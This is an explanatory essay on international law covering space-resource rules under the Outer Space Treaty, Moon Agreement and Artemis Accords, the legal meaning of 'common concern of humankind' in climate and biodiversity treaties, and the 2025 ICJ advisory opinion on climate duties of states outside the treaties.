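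At the start of 2025, the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties and the Moon Agreement had 17, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA. Malaysia has since joined the Outer Space Treaty. Saudi Arabia gave notice of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2023 and left a year later, which reduced the number of parties from 18 to 17. It had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles on space exploration, six months before giving notice. The timing suggests a connection, though several other parties have signed the Accords and remained in the Moon Agreement.

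### Province and heritage

| | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Moon Agreement, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to all mankind | The exploration and use of outer space, as the "province of all mankind" | The Moon and its natural resources, as "common heritage" |
| Territory | No national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means | The same ban |
| Resources | No specific rule | Resources "in place" may not become anyone's property |
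| Benefits | Exploration and use must be for the benefit and in the interests of all countries | The future regime must share benefits equitably among the parties |
| Institution | None | The parties undertake to set up a regime when mining "is about to become feasible" |

Under article I of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, the activity of exploring and using outer space belongs to everyone. The article also leaves states free to use outer space and guarantees access to all areas of celestial bodies. Canada's delegate argued from this in April 2026 that if use is open to everyone, so is the use of resources, according to the transcript of the UN's main forum on space law (*Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). "Common heritage" is a different concept, which Canada considers inapplicable to most states because they never joined the Moon Agreement.

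The Moon Agreement applies common heritage to a place and its minerals rather than to an activity, and it also covers the other bodies of the solar system except the Earth. But it is milder than its reputation. Article 11 forbids ownership of resources "in place", which suggests that they may be owned once extracted. American negotiators read it that way in 1979 and said that the agreement imposed no moratorium on mining before the parties set up a regime to govern it. The agreement also does not require equal shares of the benefits. The regime must give special consideration to both developing countries and the countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

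Under Article 11, common heritage also "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", above all in the promise to set up a regime. The parties would have the same duties if the label were removed. Because the label takes its content from the agreement, it is very hard to argue that it imposes duties on states outside the agreement.

### Why the space powers stayed out

Argentina proposed the common heritage principle for the Moon in 1970, and the Soviet Union resisted it for most of the decade. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States blocked the Moon Agreement when the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 1979, but neither signed it. France and India signed it but never ratified it.

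The Carter administration helped negotiate the Moon Agreement. The L5 Society, a small group that wanted to build settlements in space, then campaigned against it with support from the aerospace industry. Opponents argued that no company would invest in lunar mining if a future regime could change the terms. They also expected that regime to copy the seabed rules then under negotiation. The Carter administration never asked the Senate to approve the agreement, and the Reagan administration had no interest in doing so.

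The Moon Agreement has neither the production limits nor the compulsory technology sales of the seabed rules, so part of this criticism did not apply to it. The complaint about uncertainty was better founded, because a state that joined was promising to negotiate a regime based on common heritage while other governments were still disputing the term's meaning at the law of the sea conference.

States also had very little reason to join the Moon Agreement. The law of the sea convention put the seabed regime in a single package with rules on territorial waters, fishing zones and passage through straits. Industrial states that disliked the mining rules still wanted the rest, so they had a reason to renegotiate. The Moon Agreement offered a space power almost nothing it did not already have under the 1967 treaty. Nobody could mine the Moon in 1979, so states gave up little by staying out.

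### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell the resources they obtain from asteroids and other celestial bodies. Like the American seabed law of 1980, the act disclaims any sovereignty over the place where the resources are found. Luxembourg passed a law in 2017 under which space resources can be owned, and the United Arab Emirates provided for mining permits in 2019. Japan's delegate told the United Nations meeting that a Japanese act of 2021 sets rules for licences and for acquiring ownership of the resources.

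In April 2020, President Trump signed an executive order on space resources. It rejected the idea that outer space is a global commons and instructed the Secretary of State to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary international law. If the agreement's rules ever became custom, the order would support an American claim to be a persistent objector. That claim would not extend to the ban on national appropriation, to which the United States has never objected.

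Eight states signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. In April 2026, the American delegation told the United Nations committee that 61 countries had signed. Shaw (2026) reported the 77th signature, on 19 October, in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. The Accords are not legally binding. Their signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

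The Accords have 77 signatories and the Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, but most of the signatories cannot reach the Moon, let alone mine it, so their support counts for less. The states that have joined both are more revealing. Australia belongs to all five UN space treaties, including the Moon Agreement, and was a founding signatory of the Accords. Mexico, the Netherlands, Belgium and Chile are also in both. These states can defend belonging to both, because the Moon Agreement forbids ownership only of resources in place, but nothing they have done suggests they think common heritage rules out national mining laws.

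### The UN talks on space resources

A working group of the UN space committee is drafting principles on space resource activities. Its plan ends in 2027 with a possible General Assembly resolution (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). The principles will probably not be binding, and Britain has asked for "should" instead of "shall" throughout.

The working group's drafts are a good guide to what governments agree on. Freeland and Ahmed (2025), the group's chair and vice-chair, divided *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* into ideas on which there was a common understanding and ideas on which there was not. They put the ban on national appropriation in the first part. The second part contains the sentence on extraction, which uses the same words as the Accords, as well as temporary safety zones around mining sites and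 a list of possible later work that includes benefit sharing and an international licensing mechanism. The extraction sentence still lacked a common understanding in the October draft, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

Governments' positions had changed little by April 2026. The United States told the United Nations meeting that it was counterproductive to discuss how to share the benefits before anyone had extracted resources on a large scale. Russia objected to national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals. India, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, was also concerned about such laws. It relied on non-appropriation and on space as the common province of humankind, and did not invoke common heritage. Brazil said that it would not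 regulate space mining in detail without a broad international agreement. In the United Nations general debate, Greece suggested the International Seabed Authority as one model, but the United States saw no need for any further binding agreement.

The working group's chair told the United Nations committee that a consolidated draft would follow by early September. The group scheduled the first of up to six further meetings for 24 September and aims for consensus by 2027.

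### What the 1967 treaty already limits

Nearly all states that have a space programme but are outside the Moon Agreement have consented to the limits in the Outer Space Treaty. Under the treaty, a government may not claim a crater, and it can't get round the ban by sending a company, because article VI makes each state responsible for its private operators and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Article IX requires states to have due regard to one another's interests and to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference. Any party that expects such interference may ask for consultations.

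These rules could matter a good deal at the Moon's south pole, where the ice is in a limited number of permanently shadowed craters. A company that mines one crater for years could in practice exclude everyone else without claiming the ground. The Accords provide for temporary safety zones that respect free access. Russia told the United Nations meeting that such zones would create a special legal regime for parts of celestial bodies. Much will depend on how large the zones are and how long they last.

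The duty in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty to use space for the benefit of all countries is a weaker limit. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1967, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded its understanding that the United States would decide for itself how to share the results of its space activities. Article I gives no formula or procedure that another state could use to show that this understanding is wrong.

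The hardest question is whether article II forbids mining itself. Russia argues that resources are an integral part of outer space, so the ban on appropriating outer space covers them too. The text slightly supports this reading because it rules out appropriation "by means of use". The United States replies that article I permits use and that article II does not cover resources "removed from their place". That phrase closely resembles wording in the Moon Agreement, which the United States refuses to join.

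Practice partly supports the American view. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, Soviet and Chinese probes brought back smaller amounts, and each country treated the samples as its own. In 1993 Sotheby's sold a few grains of the Soviet material at auction. Other governments did not protest. But most of this was research, which article I protects separately, and there has been almost no commercial practice. NASA agreed in 2020 to buy small quantities of lunar soil from private companies, partly to set a precedent. Japan licensed one of them, ispace, to sell it soil, but the company's landers crashed in 2023 and 2025.

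The word "inherently" in the Accords also leaves room for extraction that does amount to appropriation. If a company dug up an entire small asteroid, it would own only removed resources, yet no asteroid would remain. One of the disputed clauses in the UN draft would have states avoid destroying a celestial body this way. Germany's position seems sensible in holding that the treaty supports limited use of resources for a mission's own purposes but does not answer the questions that broader mining raises. The Outer Space Institute's paper for the working group (2024) covers existing principles but leaves aside how far the ban on appropriation reaches.

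The Accords cannot settle this for every state. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice is an authoritative guide to a treaty's meaning when it establishes the agreement of the parties, but Russia, a party to the Outer Space Treaty, disagrees. For now, the treaty limits how states may mine more than it determines whether they may mine at all.

### A ban that spread and a label that did not

The ban on national appropriation has probably become customary law. Most space lawyers think so, although no international court has ruled on it. The General Assembly, including both space powers, adopted the ban unanimously in a 1963 declaration, four years before the Outer Space Treaty. The ban has also survived a challenge. In 1976 Colombia, which had not ratified the treaty, joined other equatorial countries in claiming the parts of the geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the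 Earth's rotation, that lie above their territory. Other states rejected the claims and kept placing satellites there without asking permission. Colombia's constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country, but its delegate told the United Nations meeting in 2026 that any rules on space resources should respect non-appropriation.

Common heritage has no comparable support in space. The states that could reach the Moon did not accept it in 1979, and one of them has ordered its diplomats to oppose treating it as customary law. States have passed national mining laws despite it. Saudi Arabia left the Moon Agreement but remains in the Outer Space Treaty, and in April 2026 it endorsed non-appropriation while reporting that it was drafting national rules for exploiting space resources.

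The ban on territorial claims succeeded where common heritage did not because the space powers accepted it. They did so partly because it required so little of them. In the 1960s neither superpower wanted to race the other for territory on the Moon, so a mutual promise not to claim any suited both. But the ban, the one rule they all accept, is too narrow to determine who may take the ice at the lunar south pole or who should profit from it.

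## What did calling climate change and biodiversity a common concern commit states to?

In 1988 Malta, which had proposed common heritage status for the seabed 21 years earlier, tried to give the climate the same status. Within three months the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that called climate change a "common concern of mankind" instead. Nearly every state has since joined a treaty that uses the newer phrase, including the space powers that stayed out of the Moon Agreement. They could accept the phrase easily because it did not affect ownership or sovereignty, but it is less clear that it committed them to anything.

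### Why "heritage" became "concern"

In its *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda*, a letter of 9 September 1988, Malta asked for a declaration that the climate is part of the common heritage of mankind. According to Climate Home News' *Time capsule*, a warning from the law professor David Attard inspired the initiative. Ċensu Tabone, Malta's foreign minister, presented it to the Assembly on 24 October. He admitted that common heritage had so far been about property and economic gain, whereas nobody would profit directly from a stable climate. He called common concern a "corollary" of the heritage doctrine.

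The heritage rules did not suit climate change, which comes mostly from power stations, vehicles and farms inside states' own territory. A ban on appropriation would not have affected these, and there would have been no income to share. Common management would have given an international body authority over national energy policy, which few governments would have accepted.

Kirgis (1990), in *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate*, wrote that "heritage" became "concern" during the negotiations, and presumed that governments wanted to avoid the quarrel over what heritage meant for the seabed and outer space. He is probably right about the motive, but Malta made most of the change before the bargaining over its text began. Malta's first draft, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), used "heritage" in the title, but its first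 paragraph already recognised climate change as a common concern. Three weeks later, the revised draft, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), dropped "heritage" from the title.

The revision weakened the text in other ways. The first draft said that urgent action "must" be taken, while the second said that necessary and timely action "should" be taken. Malta had also appealed to governments to join treaties that protect the global environment, but the new version only asked them to consider joining two treaties on the ozone layer.

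The UN General Assembly adopted the text under its new title on 6 December 1988, without a vote, as resolution 43/53. In it, the Assembly urged governments to treat climate change as a priority, endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and asked for recommendations on what a future convention might contain. No paragraph requires a state to reduce its emissions. Kirgis noted that the Assembly had declined to call the text a declaration, a form the UN reserves for principles of special importance. He classed the result as "ultrasoft law", some way short of a binding rule but not legally meaningless.

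### Genetic resources inside and outside national borders

In the negotiations on biodiversity, developing countries objected to the idea of common heritage, although they had been its main supporters on the seabed. In 1983 the members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had adopted a non-binding undertaking on the genetic material of crops, which described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. For countries rich in species, this meant that foreign seed and drug companies could take samples for free and patent what they developed. Common heritage had offered poor countries a share of seabed minerals that lay outside every country's borders, but it would have required them to share the plants in their own forests.

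By 1991 the organisation's members had agreed that this heritage was subject to each state's sovereignty over its plant genetic resources. The states negotiating the Convention on Biological Diversity took the same view in 1992. Its preamble affirms that "the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind", and the next paragraph reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The negotiators took care to call conservation a common concern without making species and their genes common property. Under article 15, national governments decide who may have access to genetic resources. A foreign company normally needs the government's informed consent and has to share the benefits on agreed terms.

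The positions were reversed for life in the high seas. No state has sovereignty over the bacteria and sponges of the deep ocean, which can yield useful enzymes and drugs, and only a few countries have the ships and laboratories to exploit them. In the negotiations on a treaty for biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, developing countries therefore wanted common heritage to apply, while several industrial countries preferred the freedom of the high seas. The treaty, which states adopted in June 2023, includes both. Article 7 lists common heritage among the treaty's general principles, followed directly by the freedom of marine scientific research.

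Under article 11 of the 2023 treaty, no state may claim sovereignty or sovereign rights over marine genetic resources beyond national jurisdiction. Parties must report what they collect and must share the benefits, partly through a fund to which developed countries contribute. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification, with about 80 parties. They must hold their first conference within a year of that date.

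The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it, and Russia dissociated itself from the consensus by which the other states adopted the treaty. Although article 11 uses the words "no State", the treaty's duties bind only its parties, so an American research ship can still collect samples from the high seas without reporting them under the treaty. The ban on claims of sovereignty is more likely to bind non-parties, as it is on the seabed, because the older law of the high seas already contains a similar rule.

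### Where the treaties put the duties

The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) traces the phrase "common concern" from UN General Assembly resolution 43/53 into the preambles of the main environmental treaties. States' duties are in the numbered articles that follow those preambles.

| Treaty | What the preamble calls a common concern | Duties in the articles | United States |
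|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | "change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects" | Report emissions and adopt national programmes; the richer states also provide money | Joined in 1992; President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Biodiversity Convention, 1992 | "the conservation of biological diversity" | Prepare a national strategy, set up protected areas, share the benefits of genetic resources | Signed in 1993, never joined |
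| Paris Agreement, 2015 | "climate change" | Prepare successive national climate plans and take domestic measures to achieve their aims | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 |

Every duty in the third column would remain if the phrase "common concern" were removed from all three preambles. The articles also vary a good deal in strictness, although all three treaties use the same phrase. The Biodiversity Convention qualifies many of its duties with the words "as far as possible and as appropriate". The Paris Agreement obliges each party to prepare a climate plan but not to achieve the target in it. Neither the duties nor their strictness can be inferred from the fact that climate change and biodiversity are common concerns.

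The Paris talks also showed which words governments took seriously. Hours before the talks ended, the American delegation found that article 4 said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. It insisted on "should", because a binding target might have needed the Senate's approval, and the other governments gave way. The reference to common concern caused no comparable dispute. It appears in the preamble, where it introduces a sentence on what parties "should" consider when they act on climate change, such as their existing human rights obligations.

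Each treaty's duties bind only its parties. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, its duty under the agreement to prepare further climate plans ended, although climate change was still a common concern.

States have also used the label for matters in which a general duty would be implausible. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, found four common concerns in treaties: climate change, the conservation of biodiversity, plant genetic resources, and the safeguarding of intangible cultural heritage, such as traditional music and crafts. Hardly anyone would argue that a state outside the heritage convention owes all other states a duty to preserve a local dance.

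### The United States and the Biodiversity Convention

The United States is the only member of the United Nations that has not joined the Biodiversity Convention. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it at the Rio summit in June 1992. His administration objected to its provisions on patents, technology transfer, biotechnology and funding. President Clinton signed it a year later, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on it. American delegations attend its meetings as observers.

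The United States objected to the articles of the biodiversity convention, not to the phrase "common concern". It had let the UN General Assembly adopt that phrase for the climate without a vote in 1988, and in October 1992 it ratified a climate convention that begins with it. Its position on biodiversity is therefore consistent with accepting that conservation is a common concern, but it still has no duty under the biodiversity convention to prepare a national strategy or contribute funding.

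The case is a nearly ideal test of the label because membership of the convention is almost universal, the United States is a powerful outsider, and more than thirty years have passed. Yet no government appears to have argued seriously that the United States owes the convention's duties because biodiversity is of common concern. Other law does bind it, such as the treaty on trade in endangered species, which it joined, and the customary duty not to let activities under its control cause serious harm across borders. Because it signed the convention in 1993, it also has a minimal duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose while it has yet to decide whether to join.

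The convention does affect American companies in one respect. A drug company that wants to collect plants in Brazil has to follow Brazilian rules on access and benefit sharing, whether or not its home state is a party. That obligation comes from Brazil's sovereignty over its own territory and does not depend on calling biodiversity a common concern. Species-rich countries wanted this result when they rejected common heritage.

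### What the International Law Commission did with the phrase

The best record of what governments and their lawyers thought the label meant comes from the International Law Commission's work on the atmosphere from 2013 to 2021. The commission took up the subject on the condition that its work would not interfere with negotiations on climate change, ozone or air pollution, or add new rules to the existing treaties. In his first report to the United Nations in 2014, Shinya Murase, the member in charge, considered several legal statuses for the atmosphere, including common heritage and common concern.

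Murase then proposed a numbered guideline stating that the degradation of the atmosphere is a common concern of humankind. The General Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, was divided. According to a United Nations press summary of the 2014 debate, Micronesia supported the phrase, while Austria expected states to be reluctant to accept an all-encompassing regime. Sánchez Castillo quotes some delegations' complaint that the concept was "vague and controversial", hard to define and open to various interpretations.

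Members of the commission raised similar objections in 2015, doubting that the concept was established in international law or had enough support in state practice. Some asked how it related to duties owed to all states (*erga omnes*). Others asked whether air pollution that drifts from one country into its neighbour could concern all of humankind. According to the record of the International Law Commission (2015), one member considered Murase's guideline on common concern a statement of principle, whereas the next guideline, on the duty to protect the atmosphere, asserted an obligation. On that view, calling something a common concern creates no obligation without a separate provision.

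The commission removed the phrase from the numbered guidelines and then from the draft altogether. Sánchez Castillo reports that the commission's stated reason was that the concept's legal consequences for the atmosphere were not yet clear. The new preamble called the protection of the atmosphere "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". The commission meant this as a statement of fact about how serious the problem was, without legal implications. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 17th meeting* (2015) shows that the commission's chairman, Narinder Singh, reported the change to the legal committee that November.

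Several governments asked the International Law Commission to restore the phrase "common concern of humankind", but none of them named a duty that would follow from it. The commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2020) collects fourteen written submissions on behalf of eighteen states. Antigua and Barbuda, the five Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Portugal preferred the phrase, Germany thought it might be justified, and Japan asked the commission to reconsider. The Netherlands was unconvinced by fears about the phrase's legal consequences, since so many treaties already used it. The Nordic countries suggested clarifying the concept in the commission's commentary. Portugal went furthest, asking for a normative statement instead of a merely factual one.

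Neither Britain nor the United States said which of the two phrases it preferred. Britain doubted that the commission was the right forum, and the United States wanted the commission to stop and reconsider the whole project. One American complaint was that three draft guidelines said categorically that states "have the obligation" to do something. These submissions are a small sample, because China, India, Russia and Brazil had sent none by January 2020, but they suggest that the United States paid attention to the verbs in the numbered provisions, as it had in Paris.

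The final text of 2021 restored the phrase. Its preamble says that "atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation are a common concern of humankind", so the phrase covers the cross-border air pollution that had troubled some members in 2015. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that the phrase identifies a problem requiring cooperation from the entire international community. It added that including the phrase does not, as such, create rights and obligations, and does not entail obligations *erga omnes* in the context of the guidelines.

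The numbered guidelines in the same document do assert duties. States must exercise due diligence in protecting the atmosphere, assess the environmental impact of activities likely to cause it significant harm, and cooperate as appropriate. The commission addressed these duties to all states and based them on general international law. A state outside the climate treaties that accepts this account is already bound to take care and to cooperate. Its duties would be the same if the commission had kept the phrase "pressing concern" in the preamble.

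### A political premise or a legal principle?

On one reading of this record, common concern was a political premise for negotiations and had no legal effect. Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives ‘Common Concern’ Principle Legal Teeth*, takes this view of the period before the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, which she thinks gave the phrase legal force. The drafting history supports her view of that earlier period. Governments chose the phrase to avoid the demands of common heritage, kept it in preambles and negotiated the duties separately. The commission restored the phrase only with a statement that it creates no duties.

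The other reading is that the label made a state's conduct at home a legitimate concern of other states. Kirgis argued for a strong version of this in 1990. He accepted that resolution 43/53 prescribes no conduct, but reasoned that if climate change concerns everyone, whatever duties states have about it must be owed to everyone. Any state could therefore complain about another's emissions without showing that it had suffered special harm. If states had to wait until one of them could prove such harm, the damage to all the others might by then be very large.

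Kirgis saw a drawback in his own proposal. If every state may complain, a state that stays silent risks being taken to have accepted the conduct, so governments might object to everything as a precaution. He also limited the right to complain. In his view, a state outside a climate treaty probably could not use the "common concern" label to insist that the parties comply with it.

Thirty-one years later, the commission declined to adopt his conclusion and denied that the phrase entails duties *erga omnes*. That denial is not decisive, because it applies only "in the context of the draft guidelines" and the commission had undertaken not to add rules to the existing treaties. Under those restrictions, it could hardly have announced a new right for every state to complain. Before 2025, nobody had shown that the label entitled more states to complain, but no authoritative body had ruled out that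 effect in general.

The weaker version of the second reading, which only denies states the defence that a matter is purely domestic, has much better support. Sánchez Castillo reports broad agreement among scholars that common concern covers problems no state can solve alone and requires balancing national sovereignty against the interests of the whole community. Dinah Shelton, whom she cites, holds that such issues no longer fall under exclusive national jurisdiction. The book chapter *Common Concern of Humankind* calls the concept a principle of international environmental law but does not address whether it is also customary law.

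Even this effect adds little for the climate. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere wherever they come from, so a government could not plausibly have called its emissions a purely internal affair even without the label. Kirgis himself thought nobody needed the label to justify international regulation of something that naturally crosses borders.

Biodiversity is different because a frog that lives in a single valley can die out without physically harming any other country. Without something like common concern, it is harder to explain why a foreign government should have any say about it. The preamble to the Biodiversity Convention gives a reason, and states that joined the convention have accepted it.

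The Amazon fires of 2019 showed how far that reason goes. Several European governments criticised Brazil's handling of the rainforest, and President Macron of France threatened to oppose a trade agreement over it. President Bolsonaro told the General Assembly that September that it was a fallacy to call the Amazon the heritage of humankind. He was right about the legal status, since the forest on Brazil's territory is under Brazilian sovereignty. But this did not answer the criticism, because a government can accept Brazil's sovereignty and still object to the forest's destruction. By joining the climate convention and the Biodiversity Convention, Brazil had agreed that climate change and the conservation of biodiversity were common concerns. To show that Brazil had broken the law, its critics would still have needed to identify a specific duty in one of the treaties or in custom.

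## What did the International Court of Justice say in 2025 about states outside the climate treaties?

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that customary law binds every state on climate change, whether or not it belongs to a climate treaty. Each state must take care that activities under its control do not significantly harm the climate system, and must cooperate with other states in good faith. The Court added that a state outside the treaties that doesn't cooperate as the members do has to show that it is still meeting these duties, and that any state may complain if it fails to meet them.

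The General Assembly requested the opinion by consensus in March 2023, after Vanuatu took up a proposal from law students in the Pacific. The Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow when they cause significant harm. Nearly a hundred states took part in the proceedings. The text is in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of States* (2025). All fifteen judges voted for every conclusion, though eleven added their own opinions or declarations. The Court limited itself to existing law and did not decide whether any particular state had broken it.

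### The duty to prevent significant harm

This duty grew out of a dispute over fumes that drifted into the United States from a smelter at Trail, in Canada. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another's. The International Court of Justice stated a broader version of the rule in 1949. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it said that states must also ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of areas beyond national control. In 2010, in a case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent environmental harm to another state.

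Most participants in the 2025 proceedings accepted that this duty covers climate change. Others argued that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the Trail fumes, whereas climate change comes from the accumulated emissions of every country. The Court rejected this narrower reading, relying mainly on its 1996 statement.

The Court did not survey how states have treated one another's emissions, although the International Law Commission's method for identifying custom would suggest doing so. Such a survey would probably have found few governments accusing another of breaking customary law by burning coal. The better defence of the Court is that it was applying an established general rule to a new kind of harm, and a general rule doesn't need fresh state practice for every new pollutant. Still, extending a rule from one smelter to the energy policy of the whole world is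 a large step, and the objectors were not unreasonable.

The Court also addressed the difficulty that no single power station changes the climate. The duty arises from the risk created by all emissions together, even where it is hard to tell how much of the harm one state caused. Each state has to consider what the activities under its control add to the total.

### What due diligence includes

The duty requires a state to act with due diligence, which means making a proper effort. A state does not breach the duty just because harm occurs. How much effort it must make depends on how likely and serious the harm is. Because the science of climate change is well established, the Court called the standard for climate harm "stringent".

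A diligent state has laws and other measures designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. These measures must cover private companies as well as public bodies, and the state must monitor and enforce them. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs, and it should use readily available technology, though cost counts in deciding what is reasonable. The precautionary approach is also part of the standard, so a state should not delay preventive action because some scientific uncertainty remains.

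Some of the requirements are procedural. States must assess the environmental impact of particularly significant projects before they go ahead, using the best available science. The assessment may have to include downstream effects, which for a new oil field could mean the emissions from burning the oil. In some cases a state must also notify other states of a risk and consult them. The Court thought this especially warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts on the climate, and gave the example of a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to greenhouse gas emissions.

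The standard varies with a state's means. A rich state with a capable administration must do more than a poor one, and a state must do more as its economy grows. The Court refused to simply divide states into developed and developing. It also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

The role of international standards is the most awkward element for a state outside the climate treaties. The Court said that these standards can come from non-binding norms, including certain decisions of the treaties' regular conferences, where an outside state has no vote. The same problem arises with the International Seabed Authority, but the effect is milder here because a conference decision helps a court judge whether the outside state took enough care, without binding that state.

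### Cooperation without an obligation to sign

The Court found the duty to cooperate in the UN Charter, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, many environmental treaties and declarations, and related state practice. It also gave the practical reason that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little.

The Court said that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. For the climate, it said, this requires agreement on genuine forms of cooperation, such as those in the Paris Agreement. These statements are a little hard to reconcile, since a state can hardly be free to refuse every treaty and also be obliged to agree. They are compatible if states must seriously seek agreement but the result need not be a treaty. For example, two governments could coordinate their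 emission targets through a joint political declaration.

The Court specified that states must work together towards concrete emission reduction targets, or towards a method for determining what each should contribute. They may choose how to regulate their own emissions, but they may not present their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". A government therefore has no defence under customary international law in calling its emissions a purely domestic matter.

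Signing a treaty does not always fulfil a state's obligations either. The Court said that customary international law is the standard for judging whether the existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states must do more together, possibly by taking on new treaty obligations.

The duty is easier to apply to a state that stops attending meetings than to one that attends every meeting and rejects every proposal. The second state may be negotiating honestly or stalling, and the Court gave no test for telling which.

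### How the treaties affect the customary duties

Treaty rules and customary rules exist side by side, even where they cover the same matter. The Court said that each helps to interpret the other. The climate treaties, and what states do to carry them out, help show how much care customary law requires, while customary law helps clarify vague treaty articles.

Some participants had argued that the climate treaties are *lex specialis*, a special body of law that displaces the general rules. The Court held that the treaties do not generally exclude other rules. Even if they did, a state that has rejected the Paris Agreement couldn't easily rely on it to escape the law that applies to everyone else, because a special rule displaces a general one only between the states it binds. Such a state would have to argue that no customary duty on the climate exists.

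Members of the climate treaties get some benefit from membership. The Court wrote that, at "the present stage", a member's full and good-faith compliance with the treaties, as the Court interpreted them, "suggests" that it substantially complies with customary law too. But the Court warned that complying with the treaties does not by itself fulfil the customary duties. Customary law could require more, for example if scientists found that the danger was greater than governments had assumed when they negotiated the treaties.

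### What paragraph 315 requires of a non-party

The Court dealt with states outside the treaties in the four sentences of paragraph 315. The paragraph applies to any state that is not a party to "one or more" of the three climate treaties: the 1992 convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. It therefore covers a state that has joined the convention but not the Paris Agreement.

The Court said that the customary obligations of a state outside the climate treaties "find expression, at least in part" in the general practice of states that accords with the treaties. Members' conduct therefore helps determine what that state owes, although the treaties themselves do not bind it. Members' compliance with their own treaty is weak evidence of custom, but the Court avoided most of this problem because it had already derived the two duties from other material. It used the members'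 practice to work out what the duties require in detail.

Under the second sentence, customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they belong to the treaties, so a state cannot reduce its customary obligations by leaving a treaty. But two states with the same obligation may have to make very different efforts, because due diligence depends on their means.

Third, the Court accepted that a non-party may fulfil its customary duties without joining the treaties, if it cooperates with the members in a way equivalent to a member's. Such a state might have enforceable limits on emissions, publish its emissions data, take part in the talks as an observer and help poorer countries to adapt. The Court said only that it is "possible" that such a state "may, in certain instances" comply. A non-party that does everything a member does therefore gets a weaker assurance that it is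 complying than a member does. The most likely reason is that other states can check a member's reports under the treaties, though the Court did not explain the difference.

Under the fourth sentence, a non-party that does not cooperate in this way "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to its customary obligations. In ordinary litigation, the state that alleges a fact has to prove it. In the pulp mills case, the Court had expressly refused to hold that the precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. The Court cited no authority in paragraph 315 for placing the burden on the non-party, and the conclusions the judges voted on do not mention this burden.

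On a strict reading, the complaining state would only need to point out that the outsider had neither joined the treaties nor done anything equivalent. The outsider would then lose unless it proved that it had been diligent. On a more modest reading, a member can use its record under the treaties as evidence of diligence, while an outsider must provide other evidence. The modest reading fits the Court's earlier case law better, but the word "full" favours the strict one, so a future court could choose either.

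On both readings, staying outside the treaties is not itself unlawful, and failing to cooperate the way members do is not automatic proof of a breach. But a state outside the treaties can no longer settle the matter by saying that it never signed. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research group that follows environmental negotiations, made a similar point soon after the opinion came out. Its *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) called the finding that states have duties beyond the climate treaties significant because states might withdraw from those treaties, and gave the United States as an example.

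### Which states may complain, and what they may ask for

In paragraph 440, the Court said that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas", so they owe their customary duties on the climate to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*). It noted separately that the climate convention and the Paris Agreement acknowledge climate change as a common concern of humankind that needs a global response, and concluded that the parties owe their treaty duties to all the other parties (*erga omnes partes*).

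The Court named only one customary duty in this passage, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. The commentary *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* also includes the duty to cooperate. That seems right, because the Court wrote more generally of states' obligations to protect the climate system.

The Court then applied article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which covers complaints by uninjured states. It said that any state, injured or not, may invoke responsibility for a breach of the customary duties on the climate and pursue a claim. This settles much of the doubt Starrenburg raised about such claims under custom, although none has yet succeeded.

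| | State injured by the breach | State not injured |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of custom | May complain | May complain, whichever state it is |
| Breach of a climate treaty | May complain if it is a party | May complain if it is a party |
| An end to the breach, and guarantees against repetition | May ask for both | May ask for both |
| Reparation | For its own losses | Only for the injured state or others whom the duty protects |

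Under the rule in the second row, states outside a treaty cannot face claims under it or make them. The United States cannot demand that China keep its promises under the Paris Agreement, but either country could complain under customary law about the other's emissions.

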